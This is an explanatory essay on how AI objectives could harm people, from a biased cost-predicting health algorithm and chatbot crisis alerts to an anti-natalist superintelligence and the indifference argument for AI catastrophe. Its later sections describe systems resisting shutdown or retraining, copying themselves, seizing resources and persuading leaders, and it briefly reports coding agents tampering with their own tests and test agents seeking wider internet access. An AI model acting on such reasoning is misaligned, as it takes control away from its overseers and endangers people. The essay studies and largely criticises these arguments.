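People can also agree to interference in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise an AI system to hold them to their own longer-term goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else picks the goals. The group, which includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, wants AI systems to actively support human flourishing, but warns that without this distinction doing so could become paternalistic.

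### When cost stood in for need

No publicly known AI system has confined people to lengthen their lives, but health care offers a well-documented case of a sensible-looking proxy that went wrong on a large scale. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, and many use software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. The industry estimates that tools of this type assess about 200 million people in the United States each year.

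The researchers had the scores and later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital's system automatically picked out patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8, although the software rated their needs as equal. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the cut-off, but 46.5% in a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until the gap in illness closed.

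The software didn't use race. It predicted the cost of each patient's care for the following year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because of barriers to getting care and differences in how the health system treated them. The cost predictions were accurate for both groups, so anyone testing the software against its objective would have found little wrong.

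Doctors had the final say over most patients but corrected only a little of the bias, perhaps because they were working from a list the software had already ranked. Black patients were 19.2% of those who enrolled. Random selection among people with the same scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing the people with the worst predicted health at each score would have produced 26.9%.

The manufacturer, Optum, repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and also found that Black patients had more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores, an excess of 48,772. When the researchers and the company replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading", according to an article in the AI Incident Database. New York regulators told the company to stop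 using the product or produce evidence against the study, as Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports.

Obermeyer (2024) told the US Senate in written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, that many of the biased algorithms were still in use despite the fix, and that developers often sold predictions of cost as predictions of "health needs". Hospital ratings can go wrong in a similar way. Obermeyer and colleagues note that judging hospitals by deaths or readmissions penalises those that serve poorer patients.

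This case is good evidence that a well-meant health objective can do widespread harm for years before anybody notices. It is weaker evidence for the protection claim. The software withheld help when it should have offered it. It also only ranked patients, so it could not find a drastic way to improve its score. The researchers could detect the error because they had separate records of how ill people were, but there is no comparable record of how much people value their freedom.

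### Training chatbots for users' long-term good

Chatbot developers face a milder version of the choice between what people want and what is good for them. Training on human raters' preferences rewards a model for pleasing users in the moment. Anderson, Vold and colleagues argue that this serves people badly when they ask about relationships or hard decisions. In their example, a user keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a kind answer each time, but several weeks of such answers help the user put off facing the truth.

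One proposal is for companies to offer an optional mode that trains models on later outcomes, such as less regret or steady progress towards the user's own goals. Users could choose whether the model acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The coach would have to explain its objections briefly, and users could overrule it.

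One objection is that long-term well-being is hard to measure and that following people for weeks invades their privacy. Anderson and colleagues agree that measurement is difficult, but point out that companies already optimise for engagement, which also affects people's lives and gets less scrutiny. They respond to the charge of paternalism by saying that the mode is optional and reversible, though they concede that defaults and labels can still steer people.

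If a model is scored on reducing users' regret, it could also score well by changing how users judge their choices afterwards, much as a system could raise *q* by changing its captives.

### Alerting someone in a crisis

A chatbot that tells a relative about a suicidal user gives up some of the user's privacy to protect them. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, so even a small error rate would affect many of them.

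In May 2026 OpenAI, which was facing lawsuits from bereaved families, began offering adults an optional feature called Trusted Contact. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a user names one adult, who must accept the role. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation. Trained reviewers then assess the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up, without any transcript. OpenAI admits that a notification may not always reflect what the person is going through.

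This is close to Odysseus's arrangement, except that the user can cancel it at any time by removing the contact. It protects only people who set it up beforehand, and NPR warns that someone already in crisis may find it hard to set up.

Parents can receive similar alerts about a teenager whose account is linked to theirs. The advocacy group Common Sense Media tested the alerts with 450 prompts, and only two went out, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI disputes the findings. How bad the figure is depends on how many of the prompts warranted an alert.

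Too much intervention also does harm. *InvisibleBench* (2025) points out that sending people to a crisis line when they are only venting erodes their trust. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. About a fifth had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One worried that a hospital stay would leave a husband with Alzheimer's disease without care.

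The participants also ranked possible replies to a message about suicide. Immediately connecting the user to a human was the first choice of 21.8% and the last choice of 24.8%. Varadarajan and colleagues scored how much people preferred crisis resources or a human over further conversation with the chatbot. The score was 1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, 0.54 among those with any, and 0.07 among those with two or more signs of risk. The people an alert is meant to protect want it least, so automatic alerts might teach some of them to stop confiding in the chatbot. But the rankings concern an imagined message and don't show which reply would keep people safest.

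A suicidal crisis can meet the usual conditions for paternalism because the harm is grave and the person may be unable to think properly. But refusing help doesn't prove that someone is unable to think properly. Chatbots differ widely in how they treat a refusal. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. All of them recommended outside help at first. The simulated user then refused up to ten times, and the average number of refusals before a chatbot gave up ranged from 0.01 to 9.94. In all five comparisons between two versions of a chatbot, the newer version gave up sooner.

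Nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. The most persistent one, Gemini 3.7 Flash, rarely asked whether the user was safe once the conversation had moved on. Only 2% of the replies that urged users to get help asked what was stopping them. Asking wouldn't override anyone's choice, and it might reveal a problem that someone could solve, such as who would look after the husband.

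## Could a moral machine conclude that humans should not exist?

In the climate and confinement scenarios, the machine's objective leaves out something people care about, such as their lives or their freedom. Metzinger's superintelligence has no such gap in its objective. People accept it as a better moral philosopher than any human, and it advises governments and helps in many other ways. After studying human behaviour and the human brain, it works out what people's values imply when applied consistently, and concludes that it would be best if no more conscious beings came into existence.

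Anti-natalism is the view that it is wrong, or at least bad, to bring new people into the world. As Metzinger notes, anti-natalists generally don't call for killing anyone, and their position amounts to humanity peacefully ending its own existence. The scenario is a thought experiment, not a prediction. It ends when the machine "decides to act benevolently", without specifying what the machine does. The essay then imagines the machine gently trying to persuade people, who would probably declare war on it.

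### The machine's reasoning

The argument has four premises:

1. Most conscious lives contain more suffering than happiness, even if the beings living them don't notice.
2. Reducing suffering has priority over creating happiness.
3. Nobody suffers from not existing.
4. People reject the conclusion because they are biased towards existence, not because they have a good reason.

The first two premises can partly substitute for each other. Suppose a life contains 60 units of happiness and 40 of suffering, and a unit of suffering counts *k* times as much as a unit of happiness. The life is then worth 60 − 40*k*, which is 20 if *k* is 1 and −20 if *k* is 2. A machine that gave suffering double weight would therefore oppose creating this mostly happy life. A machine that weighed the two equally would oppose creating only lives that contain more suffering than happiness.

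### Are most lives bad?

Metzinger's machine finds that living creatures almost never achieve even a neutral balance. The philosopher David Benatar, the best-known anti-natalist, is similarly gloomy about humans. According to Knutsson's *The world destruction argument* (2019), he thinks that unpleasant experiences and frustrated desires fill much of human life, and that people's ratings of their own lives are too biased to trust. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, lists figures that pessimists could cite, including 735 million malnourished people and 280 million with depression. These figures show a huge amount of suffering, but not that most lives are bad. The malnourished are about 9% of humanity, and the list leaves out everything that goes well.

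The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, thinks the average life is clearly positive, but he presents this as an impression, not a measurement. Asking people wouldn't settle this, because the argument that humans should not exist discounts their answers in advance. Metzinger stipulates that the machine has better evidence.

The premise is more plausible for some animals. Knutsson cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave caged laying hens −8 and −7, and beef cattle 6 and 2. They gave chickens raised for meat 3 and −8, which shows how uncertain such judgments are. Many wild species have large numbers of offspring, most of which die young.

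Metzinger accepts that the premise might be false, or that people could make it false. In his Scenario 2, the superintelligence helps people change their brains so that their lives have a positive balance. A machine able to do this would have little reason to prefer an end to humanity, much as cleaner technology removed the reason to get rid of people in the climate model. Metzinger points out that wild animals would still suffer. But they would also suffer if only humans disappeared, and no one would be left to help them.

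### Does suffering matter more than happiness?

Metzinger supports the second premise by noting that most people think it more urgent to help someone who is suffering than to make a happy person happier. But that is a judgment about whom to help first. Hospitals make a similar judgment when they treat the worst injuries first, and it doesn't imply that their patients should never have been born.

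Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone equally. Negative utilitarianism tells people to minimise suffering instead. Ord distinguishes four versions and argues against each:

- If only suffering counts, nothing is lost when a joyful utopia becomes a place where people's only pleasures are muzak and potatoes.
- If happiness counts but can never outweigh any suffering, it would be right to reduce the utopia to muzak and potatoes to spare one person a prick from a rose thorn.
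- If happiness can outweigh mild suffering but not extreme suffering, there must be a sharp break somewhere. Between agony and a pinprick lies a long series of barely different pains, and at some point a tiny step would have to make an infinite difference.
- If suffering merely counts for more, the theory can forbid things that are good for everyone. Suppose each person would accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 of happiness, with both measured by how much they affect that person's well-being. If suffering counts three times as much, the exchange is worth 10 − 15 = −5, so it is wrong even though everybody gains.

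Knutsson replies that there is no positive well-being. On this radical view, what people call pleasure is relief or the absence of trouble, so the people in the utopia were never above neutral. People who have enjoyed music without feeling bad beforehand may doubt this. Knutsson concedes that the disagreement seems to come down to basic judgments that neither side can prove.

Ord also writes that, as far as is known, no mainstream philosopher has ever supported negative utilitarianism. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* disputes this and lists several counterexamples, including J. W. N. Watkins, who described himself as "sort of negative utilitarian". Negative utilitarianism is a minority view, but humans can hold it too.

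### Not existing, and wanting to exist

The third premise is hard to deny. A person who never exists doesn't suffer, but they don't benefit either, so it is odd for Metzinger's machine to conclude that non-existence is in the best interest of future beings. Benatar, as Torres summarises him, tries to support that conclusion by arguing that the absence of pain is good even if there is nobody to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is merely not bad. Someone who thinks both absences are neutral will not accept this argument. In any case, the premise doesn't justify killing, because a living person has a future to lose.

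The fourth premise attributes disagreement to bias. Metzinger argues that evolution has given people an "existence bias", a drive to prolong their lives almost regardless of what those lives are like. This is plausible, since creatures indifferent to survival would have left few descendants. The same is true of creatures indifferent to injury, so evolution equally explains why pain feels so urgent, which is part of the case for the second premise. If the machine dismisses the drive to survive because it evolved, it needs a reason to trust the urgency of pain.

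People can also have reasons for wanting to live. Lukas Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment*, finds merit in the idea of existence bias and in giving priority to suffering, but objects that the scenario covers only how life feels and leaves out the goals that give people's lives meaning. A novelist may spend ten years on mostly frustrating work and be right to think it was worth it.

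### Who defines ethics for the machine?

Gloor's main objection is that the scenario doesn't specify enough to determine what the machine would conclude. Before a machine can reason about ethics, its creators have to decide what counts as ethics, and people mean different things by the word. Training the machine on examples doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody has to choose and label the examples.

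The conclusion also depends on how the machine determines people's values. If it infers them from choices, it will conclude that a smoker who wishes to quit values cigarettes. If it works out what a better-informed and more consistent version of the smoker would want, it will probably conclude the opposite. Gloor points out that a machine using the first method could never find that people have a bias towards existence, because their choices would define their values. The second method could produce Metzinger's result, but there are many ways to make a person's conflicting values consistent, and most people might reject the one the machine used.

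So an anti-natalist conclusion would partly reflect the designers' decisions, even if every later step were logical. That would make it less like a discovery, but it could still happen, because designers could choose a method without realising that it leads there.

Gloor asks whether people should rule out such a conclusion in advance. A veto would protect them from a machine with a strange idea of ethics. It would also keep them from ever learning that they were wrong, and people in the past were confidently wrong about slavery. Gloor doesn't settle how much to leave open, but prefers a future that has very broad support, contains comparatively little suffering and includes safeguards against catastrophic mistakes. Seeking broad support would probably rule out universal anti-natalism, but not Scenario 2.

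### The ruler with a painless weapon

Philosophers debated a more violent version of this scenario long before modern AI. In *Negative Utilitarianism*, R. N. Smart (1958) imagines a ruler with a weapon that can kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and a negative utilitarian ruler would have a duty to use it. Smart considers using it plainly wicked and takes this as a reason to reject the theory.

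Smart was replying to Karl Popper, who had proposed minimising suffering alongside two other principles, tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. According to Ord, Popper answered that these were rules of thumb for public policy, not a complete theory of right and wrong. Smart had already considered whether the principle against tyranny would stop the ruler. He argued that it would not, because tyranny is bad for the misery it causes in the long run, and nobody would be left to suffer after the weapon went off. His argument works only if tyranny is bad solely because of its effects.

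*Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) revises negative utilitarianism by adding a second basic need, to run one's own life, and holds that frustrating this need is as bad as causing suffering. On this view, nobody has a duty to end humanity if it chooses to continue, however much suffering follows. Häyry still thinks voluntary extinction would be rational and that people have a strong but not final duty not to have children. A machine with these values might argue for extinction, but it would have no duty to impose it.

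Knutsson replies that ordinary utilitarianism has the same problem. Suppose the people now alive would have 120 units of happiness and 20 of suffering between them, a balance of 100. A machine could painlessly kill them all and create other beings with 200 units of happiness and 70 of suffering, a balance of 130. This would be right under ordinary utilitarianism because the balance improves, but wrong under negative utilitarianism because suffering rises from 20 to 70. A machine that valued happiness could therefore also have a reason to replace humanity, though this doesn't solve the problem for negative utilitarianism.

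Another defence is that killing everyone would rarely be the best way to reduce suffering in practice. Knutsson mentions that wild animals might fill the space people left, and that an AI capable of killing everyone might spread beyond Earth and create far more beings that suffer. These are guesses about the distant future, and a machine confident in different guesses could reach a different answer.

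### Rules against causing harm

D'Alessandro (2024) argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that giving a machine strict duties instead of a total to maximise wouldn't solve the problem. Deontology is the family of moral theories based on duties and rights. Many versions hold that the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. Having a child harms the child by causing it pain and benefits it by causing it pleasure. On these views, having the child is therefore wrong unless the pleasure is very much greater than the pain. This argument doesn't assume that most lives are bad.

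Such a machine might only refuse to help a fertility clinic. Deontologists usually think a duty governs a person's own conduct, so a duty not to create people wouldn't require stopping others from doing so. D'Alessandro describes a worrying exception, in which the machine expects people to use it, or a later version of it, to create enormous numbers of new beings, for example by settling the galaxy. If its duty is to minimise the wrongs it will itself commit, it might disable roughly 10^10 people now to avoid helping to create 10^23 beings later. Some philosophers accept that it can be right to commit a smaller wrong to avoid committing larger ones oneself. A machine forbidden ever to commit the smaller wrong could still try persuasion, or sterilise people if it didn't count that as a serious violation.

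### Putting ecosystems first

A machine could also conclude from environmental ethics that humans should not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* explains that, in human-centred ethics, environmental destruction can be wrong because people's well-being depends on a sustainable environment. This gives no reason to get rid of people. Biocentric ethics, by contrast, holds that every living thing matters morally for its own sake, and ecocentric ethics extends this to wholes such as species and ecosystems.

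The best-known ecocentric theory is the land ethic, which the American conservationist Aldo Leopold set out in a book published in 1949. It holds that an action is right when it tends to preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of the community of living things. J. Baird Callicott, who developed the theory further, says in *The land ethic* that it is the most popular environmental ethic among professional conservationists and the least popular among professional philosophers.

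Many philosophers dislike what the land ethic seems to imply for people. Peped's *Ethical Theories and the Environment* sets out the problem. Callicott held that the land ethic requires culling a white-tailed deer if that is necessary to protect the whole community. Humans belong to the same community, so consistency would seem to require culling them too. William Aiken, quoted in *Inherit the Wasteland*, thought the view would require people to "eliminate 90 percent of our numbers". Tom Regan, a defender of animal rights, called it "environmental fascism".

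Callicott rejects the charge. On his reading of Leopold, which Social Science Library summarises, the land ethic adds to ordinary human morality. People keep their duties to their families and fellow citizens and acquire further duties to the land. Callicott later held that individuals, as well as the community, have value in their own right, and proposed two principles for settling conflicts. Duties from older and closer communities take precedence over those from newer and more distant ones, and stronger interests take precedence over weaker ones.

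These principles would let a forest's survival outweigh a company's profits without making the loggers expendable. But *On Callicott's Second-Order Principles* (2005) objects that Callicott never explains clearly how to identify and compare communities, so the first principle doesn't always give a definite answer. People can fill such gaps with common sense, but a machine would need a more exact rule, especially where an ecosystem and the people living in it can't both survive.

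Biocentric ethics is less open to the charge of sacrificing individuals for a whole, because it holds that each organism matters, including each human. It is harder to apply when organisms' interests conflict. Paul Taylor, a leading biocentrist, proposed rules for such cases, including a right of self-defence and a rule that basic interests outweigh trivial ones, though biocentrism is criticized in an article on OpenMind for having no such criteria. Under Taylor's rules, much of what people do would be wrong, but it would not follow that humans should not exist.

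The popular version of the environmental claim has a similar gap. Writing in Merion West, the transhumanist Zoltan Istvan predicts that an AGI will ask whether humans are good stewards of the planet and quickly decide that they are not. Even if that is correct, it doesn't follow that humans should die. A farmer who ruins a field can learn better methods or lose control of the field. Istvan also considers gentler responses, such as technological fixes or an AI that goes on strike. Part of his argument isn't ethical, since he expects the AGI to want a healthy planet for its own use. To conclude that humans should not exist, one would also have to show that ecosystems outweigh human lives and that nothing milder would protect the ecosystems.

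### Dying out and being gone

Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct, which arguments for extinction often conflate. Going extinct could involve billions of violent deaths or only a long decline in births, but the resulting condition is the same. Nearly everyone, including most people who favour extinction, agrees that violent deaths would be terrible, but they disagree about whether the absence of humans would itself be bad.

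On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only insofar as dying out involves suffering or early death. On further-loss views, being extinct is an additional loss because there would be no more happy lives, art, science or jokes. On pro-extinctionist views, a world without people would be better than the present one, because life contains so much suffering or because people do so much damage to other species.

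| View | AI kills everyone | AI persuades everyone to stop having children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, because of the suffering and early deaths | Not bad, if the choice is free and nobody suffers |
| Further-loss | Very bad, for the same reasons and because of the lost future | Still very bad |
| Pro-extinctionist | Dying out is very bad for most, but the result is an improvement | An improvement, achieved acceptably |

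Torres cites Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion more people could live if humanity lasts another ten million years. Anyone who counts the loss of those lives as a harm will think even a peaceful extinction is a disaster, and the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children the greatest conceivable crime. Torres mostly accepts the equivalence view but would still make great efforts to prevent a catastrophe, because the deaths alone would justify them.

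The distinction matters for Metzinger's scenario because the machine's premises are about being extinct and don't show that any particular way of dying out is acceptable. Most environmental pro-extinctionists recognise this. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose motto is "May we live long and die out", asks people only to stop having children. Torres names one exception, the Gaia Liberation Front, which advocates killing everyone.

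A peaceful decline could also harm people. The last generation would grow old with no younger people to look after them, and they might despair at knowing that humanity was ending. Torres notes that Benatar therefore accepts that some births might be justified so that humanity could be phased out gradually.

It is also doubtful that people would be choosing freely. D'Alessandro points out that a highly persuasive machine might need to convince only a small group of leaders, who could then persuade or force everyone else. Even if the machine told no lies, good argument would be hard to distinguish from manipulation when one side understands the other's psychology so much better.

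### Would a wiser machine be safer?

Superintelligence might not stop a machine from doing something monstrous. If there are moral facts, as moral realists believe, a machine that is better at finding out facts might discover them but not care about them, since intelligence and goals may be independent. Metzinger doesn't believe in moral facts, and the machine in the scenario only tries to make people's own moral feelings consistent. Its insight could then be no better than those feelings and the method its designers chose.

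People would also have trouble recognising moral insight in a machine. D'Alessandro lists four things that have to go right before anyone can trust a machine's moral verdict. The designers must choose the correct principles, the training must instil them, the machine must apply them correctly, and it must approximate well where it can't apply them directly. If each independently has a 90% chance of going right, the chance that all four do is about 66%. So if a machine recommends extinction, people have at least as much reason to suspect a fault in the machine as to doubt their own judgment.

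As D'Alessandro reports, the philosopher Bernard Williams went further. He imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who know that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone, and thought people would be right to resist them out of loyalty to humanity. This principle is uncomfortable because loyalty to one's own group has excused a great deal of cruelty. But a person can reject it and still refuse to let the machine act on its conclusion.

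Extinction can't be undone if the machine's conclusion turns out to be wrong. Waiting would mean that more people are born and suffer if the conclusion is right, but those people could still examine the argument and change their minds.

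## Would an AI system need to think humans harmful in order to harm them?

No, an AI system could harm people without thinking them harmful. Metzinger's machine first reaches a verdict on human existence, but many of the researchers who expect AI to cause a catastrophe describe a system that has no opinion of people. *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares humanity to crabgrass on a building site, where the builders have nothing against the crabgrass but want to put a house there.

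These researchers reject the idea of an AI that judges humanity partly because it seems to project human feelings onto a machine. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, about old science fiction magazines whose covers showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists found the woman attractive and apparently assumed that a giant insect would too. Someone who imagines an AI disgusted by pollution may be making the same mistake.

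Imagining an AI that judges humanity also suggests the wrong remedies. Treating the planet better, or keeping moral ideas out of machines, could protect people from a system that would harm them because it condemned them, but not from one that would harm them because it needed their land.

The indifference argument has three steps. A very capable system could have almost any goal. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, continued operation and freedom from interference. People use those resources and can interfere with the system.

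### Clever systems with strange goals

Bostrom calls the first step the orthogonality thesis. It holds that a system with more or less any level of intelligence can have more or less any final goal, meaning a goal pursued as an end in itself. Intelligence here means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. The name comes from the perpendicular axes of a graph, where a point's position on one axis doesn't fix its position on the other.

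The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain as most people do, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning his schedule. Similarly, an AI system could be excellent at making paper clips without evaluating whether they are worth making.

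Bostrom allows some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is about which systems are possible, so it doesn't show that developers will build a dangerous one. Bostrom does suspect, however, that a system that only calculates the digits of pi would be easier to build than one with humane values.

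MIRI supplies the missing part with an argument about training. Natural selection favoured only the passing on of genes, but people evolved a taste for sugar and fat, which was a good guide to nutrition until they invented junk food. MIRI expects training to give AI systems similar substitute goals, which would stop matching the developers' intentions once the systems became much more capable. The designers in Russell's climate example get the system to pursue the goal they gave it, but MIRI doubts that present methods could do even that for a superintelligence.

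The comparison with evolution is loose, because developers can test a system, see what went wrong and train it again. MIRI replies that tests on a system too weak to take over can't show what it would do if it were able to. This is a real difficulty, but it doesn't establish that lessons from weaker systems won't carry over to stronger ones. Engineers often test things in conditions that differ from real use, and whether those tests are useful depends on which differences matter.

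### What almost every goal needs

The idea of instrumental convergence goes back to Omohundro (2008), who argued that without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro explained that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on because it can't play when it is off.

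Besides staying in operation, Bostrom lists four things that would help with a wide range of goals: keeping the same final goal, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. The chess robot has a reason to stop its owners from retraining it to play draughts, because it would then play less chess. For software, Bostrom thinks keeping the goal may matter more than surviving. If a program can copy itself, stopping one copy does little to hinder the goal, provided the other copies still pursue it.

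An AI system doesn't need to fear death to have these tendencies. Omohundro called them "drives", a word Bostrom finds misleading. Most people feel no urge to fill in a tax return, but they do it every year because it keeps them out of trouble that would interfere with their other plans.

A modest goal may not make a system much safer. Suppose a system's goal is to have exactly 32 paper clips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to count them again, then check the counting equipment, then verify those checks. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if the system has no other goal and using resources has no downside for it, it never has a reason to stop.

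Bostrom says that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for a system that can't do it easily, and that powerful rivals complicate the reasoning in ways nobody fully understands. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) gives the example of a superintelligence that takes the resources people depend on in order to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers. In November 2026, people used AI to prove the hypothesis without taking anyone's farmland. That proof didn't need a planet's worth of computers, and the argument concerns systems that could easily seize a planet. Still, more resources can be useful for a task without being worth the effort of taking them.

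### Why people would be in the way

Muehlhauser and Bostrom quote Yudkowsky's line that the AI "does not love you, nor does it hate you", but could use your atoms for something else. Human bodies would be a tiny part of the material it could use. MIRI is more concerned that a system could use the air, water, sunlight and food that keep people alive as matter or energy for other purposes.

People could also interfere by switching the system off or by building a second superintelligence with different goals, which would be a much more serious competitor than people are. MIRI thinks that a system with an easy way to prevent this would probably use it. Even a system too powerful for people to threaten might kill them by accident. In MIRI's most extreme example, machines that build copies of themselves multiply so fast that their waste heat makes the Earth uninhabitable within months.

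Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, gave the argument its best-known current form in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, *Resources for Chapter 5* lists two of their central points, that people aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about people even slightly. The first is hard to dispute if machines can do everything people do, and most of the disagreement is about the second.

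The argument also requires the system to pursue something persistently. MIRI argues that a system able to finish long, difficult tasks will be persistent, because one that gives up or gets distracted at each obstacle won't finish them. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which constantly changes its plans but never stops trying to win, and captures pieces without disliking them. But Stockfish never tries to win by stopping its opponent from switching off the computer. A system can be persistent within a task and have no goals outside it, so the argument depends on how far future systems' persistence will extend beyond their tasks.

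### A theorem about keeping options open

A simple example makes part of this reasoning exact. Suppose a system can accept shutdown, which leads to outcome S, or stay on and choose between outcomes A, B and C. If all 24 possible rankings of these four outcomes are equally likely, the system must stay on to get its top-ranked outcome in 18 of them, or three quarters. If staying on gave it 99 outcomes to choose from instead of three, the share would be 99%.

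In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues used symmetry to prove a much more general result. If a goal ranks shutdown first, swapping shutdown in the ranking with an outcome that requires staying on produces a goal that favours staying on. Every goal that favours shutdown has a partner like this, so at least as many goals favour staying on. They also showed that similar reasoning works in complicated environments whenever the options that one choice leaves open include a copy of those the other leaves open. By this way of counting, a system that plans far enough ahead does best under most goals by keeping more options open.

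The theorem concerns perfect choices in a simplified world that the system can fully observe. A later paper by Turner and a co-author extended the idea to many imperfect decision-makers. But both results rely on counting possible goals or settings, and training doesn't pick among them at random. In the small example, six of the 24 rankings put shutdown first, and a developer who rewards a system for stopping when asked is trying to produce one of those six. Turner has since warned against treating the original theorem as evidence about trained systems.

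The theorem also does not model people. A system might keep its options open by asking its operators for more time or by finishing a task before the office closes. To conclude that it would kill anyone, one has to show that people are a large enough obstacle and that killing them is the best way to overcome it.

### Goals learned from human writing

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) claims that the indifference argument fails at its first two steps for language models. Heylighen, who studies complex systems at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, thinks that a model trained on human writing absorbs people's values along with their knowledge, because writers rarely separate the two. A language model asked to design a system that makes as many paper clips as possible will discuss wire, machinery and costs. Heylighen puts the probability that it will suggest using human flesh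 at zero, except perhaps if it was trained on too many commentaries on Bostrom.

This describes well how present chatbots answer such a question, and it makes the literal-minded paper-clip maximiser seem outdated, but it is less convincing as a guarantee. Rewarding successful results can favour conduct that respectable writers would not recommend, such as the coding agents' tampering with their own tests. MIRI adds that a system can give the answers its developers want on an ethics test without holding the values those answers express.

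Heylighen also objects that a machine devoted to one goal would have more possibilities to consider than it could compute. A chess player who looked at 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns would face about 4 × 10^88 sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe, and the real world has far more possibilities than a chess game. A system trying to remove every obstacle to paper-clip production would have to consider rust, termites, sunspots, nesting birds and endless other things, along with the side effects of each countermeasure. People cope because they use their values to judge what is relevant. Heylighen concludes that a machine flexible enough to cope would need many values that keep each other in check.

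But chess programs examine only a small number of promising sequences, and they still beat every human player. MIRI mentions AlphaGo Zero, which learned within three days to play the board game Go better than any person, without seeing any human games. It learned which moves mattered by practicing with the single goal of winning. Heylighen could fairly reply that Go, unlike the world, has fixed rules. Even so, a system can be dangerous without removing every obstacle, just as a company can drive a competitor out of business without foreseeing everything that could interfere.

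Heylighen also points out that AI has no evolved urge to survive or dominate. It doesn't maintain its own body, and a language model does nothing between prompts. This is a strong objection to stories about machines that crave power, but it doesn't apply to Omohundro's chess robot, which also lacks such an urge and stays on only to play chess. Such instrumental goals are not purely hypothetical for language models. In 2026, investigators described OpenAI test agents that sought better internet access because it might be generally useful.

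### Would cooperation be cheaper?

Some critics accept that a powerful system might have goals that conflict with people's, but doubt that it would fight over them. Most species that people could wipe out are still here. People keep bees because bees pollinate crops, avoid jellyfish because that is easier than exterminating them, and ignore plankton. Greater capability would make it easier for an AI to destroy humanity, but also easier to work with people or around them. The critics see no reason to assume that the balance would shift towards destruction.

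Whether a system does better by resisting shutdown also depends on what it loses by resisting. If each of the four outcomes in the earlier example gets a random score between 0 and 1, and resisting loses the system nothing, staying on is best 75% of the time. If resisting takes 0.25 off the score for staying on, the figure falls to 50%, and if it takes off 0.5, the figure falls to 27%. A system that expects people to fight back hard, or that can get most of what it wants by asking, has much less reason to resist.

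A related hope is that AI would trade with humans rather than harm them, because David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage implies that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. MIRI replies that this holds only if neither party would gain more by overpowering the other. Suppose that a person's work is worth 5 units a day to an AI, and that the land and energy keeping that person alive would be worth 8 in some other use. The AI gains more by trading with the person than by ignoring them, but it gains even more by taking the land and energy, unless doing so uses up more than 3 units a day. Similarly, people stopped giving most horses food and shelter in exchange for work once they had cars.

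The examples from nature are also less comforting than they appear. People have driven rainforest species extinct without setting out to, because they wanted timber and farmland. And unlike jellyfish, which can't build a rival to humanity, people who have built one superintelligence could build another.

A better argument for cooperation is that there may be many AI systems, none of them able to defeat all the others. They might then support laws and property rights that protect people too. But property rights tend to protect those who can enforce them or who have powerful protectors. If people could not enforce their rights and had no powerful protector, the systems could keep their agreements with each other and still divide up what people own.

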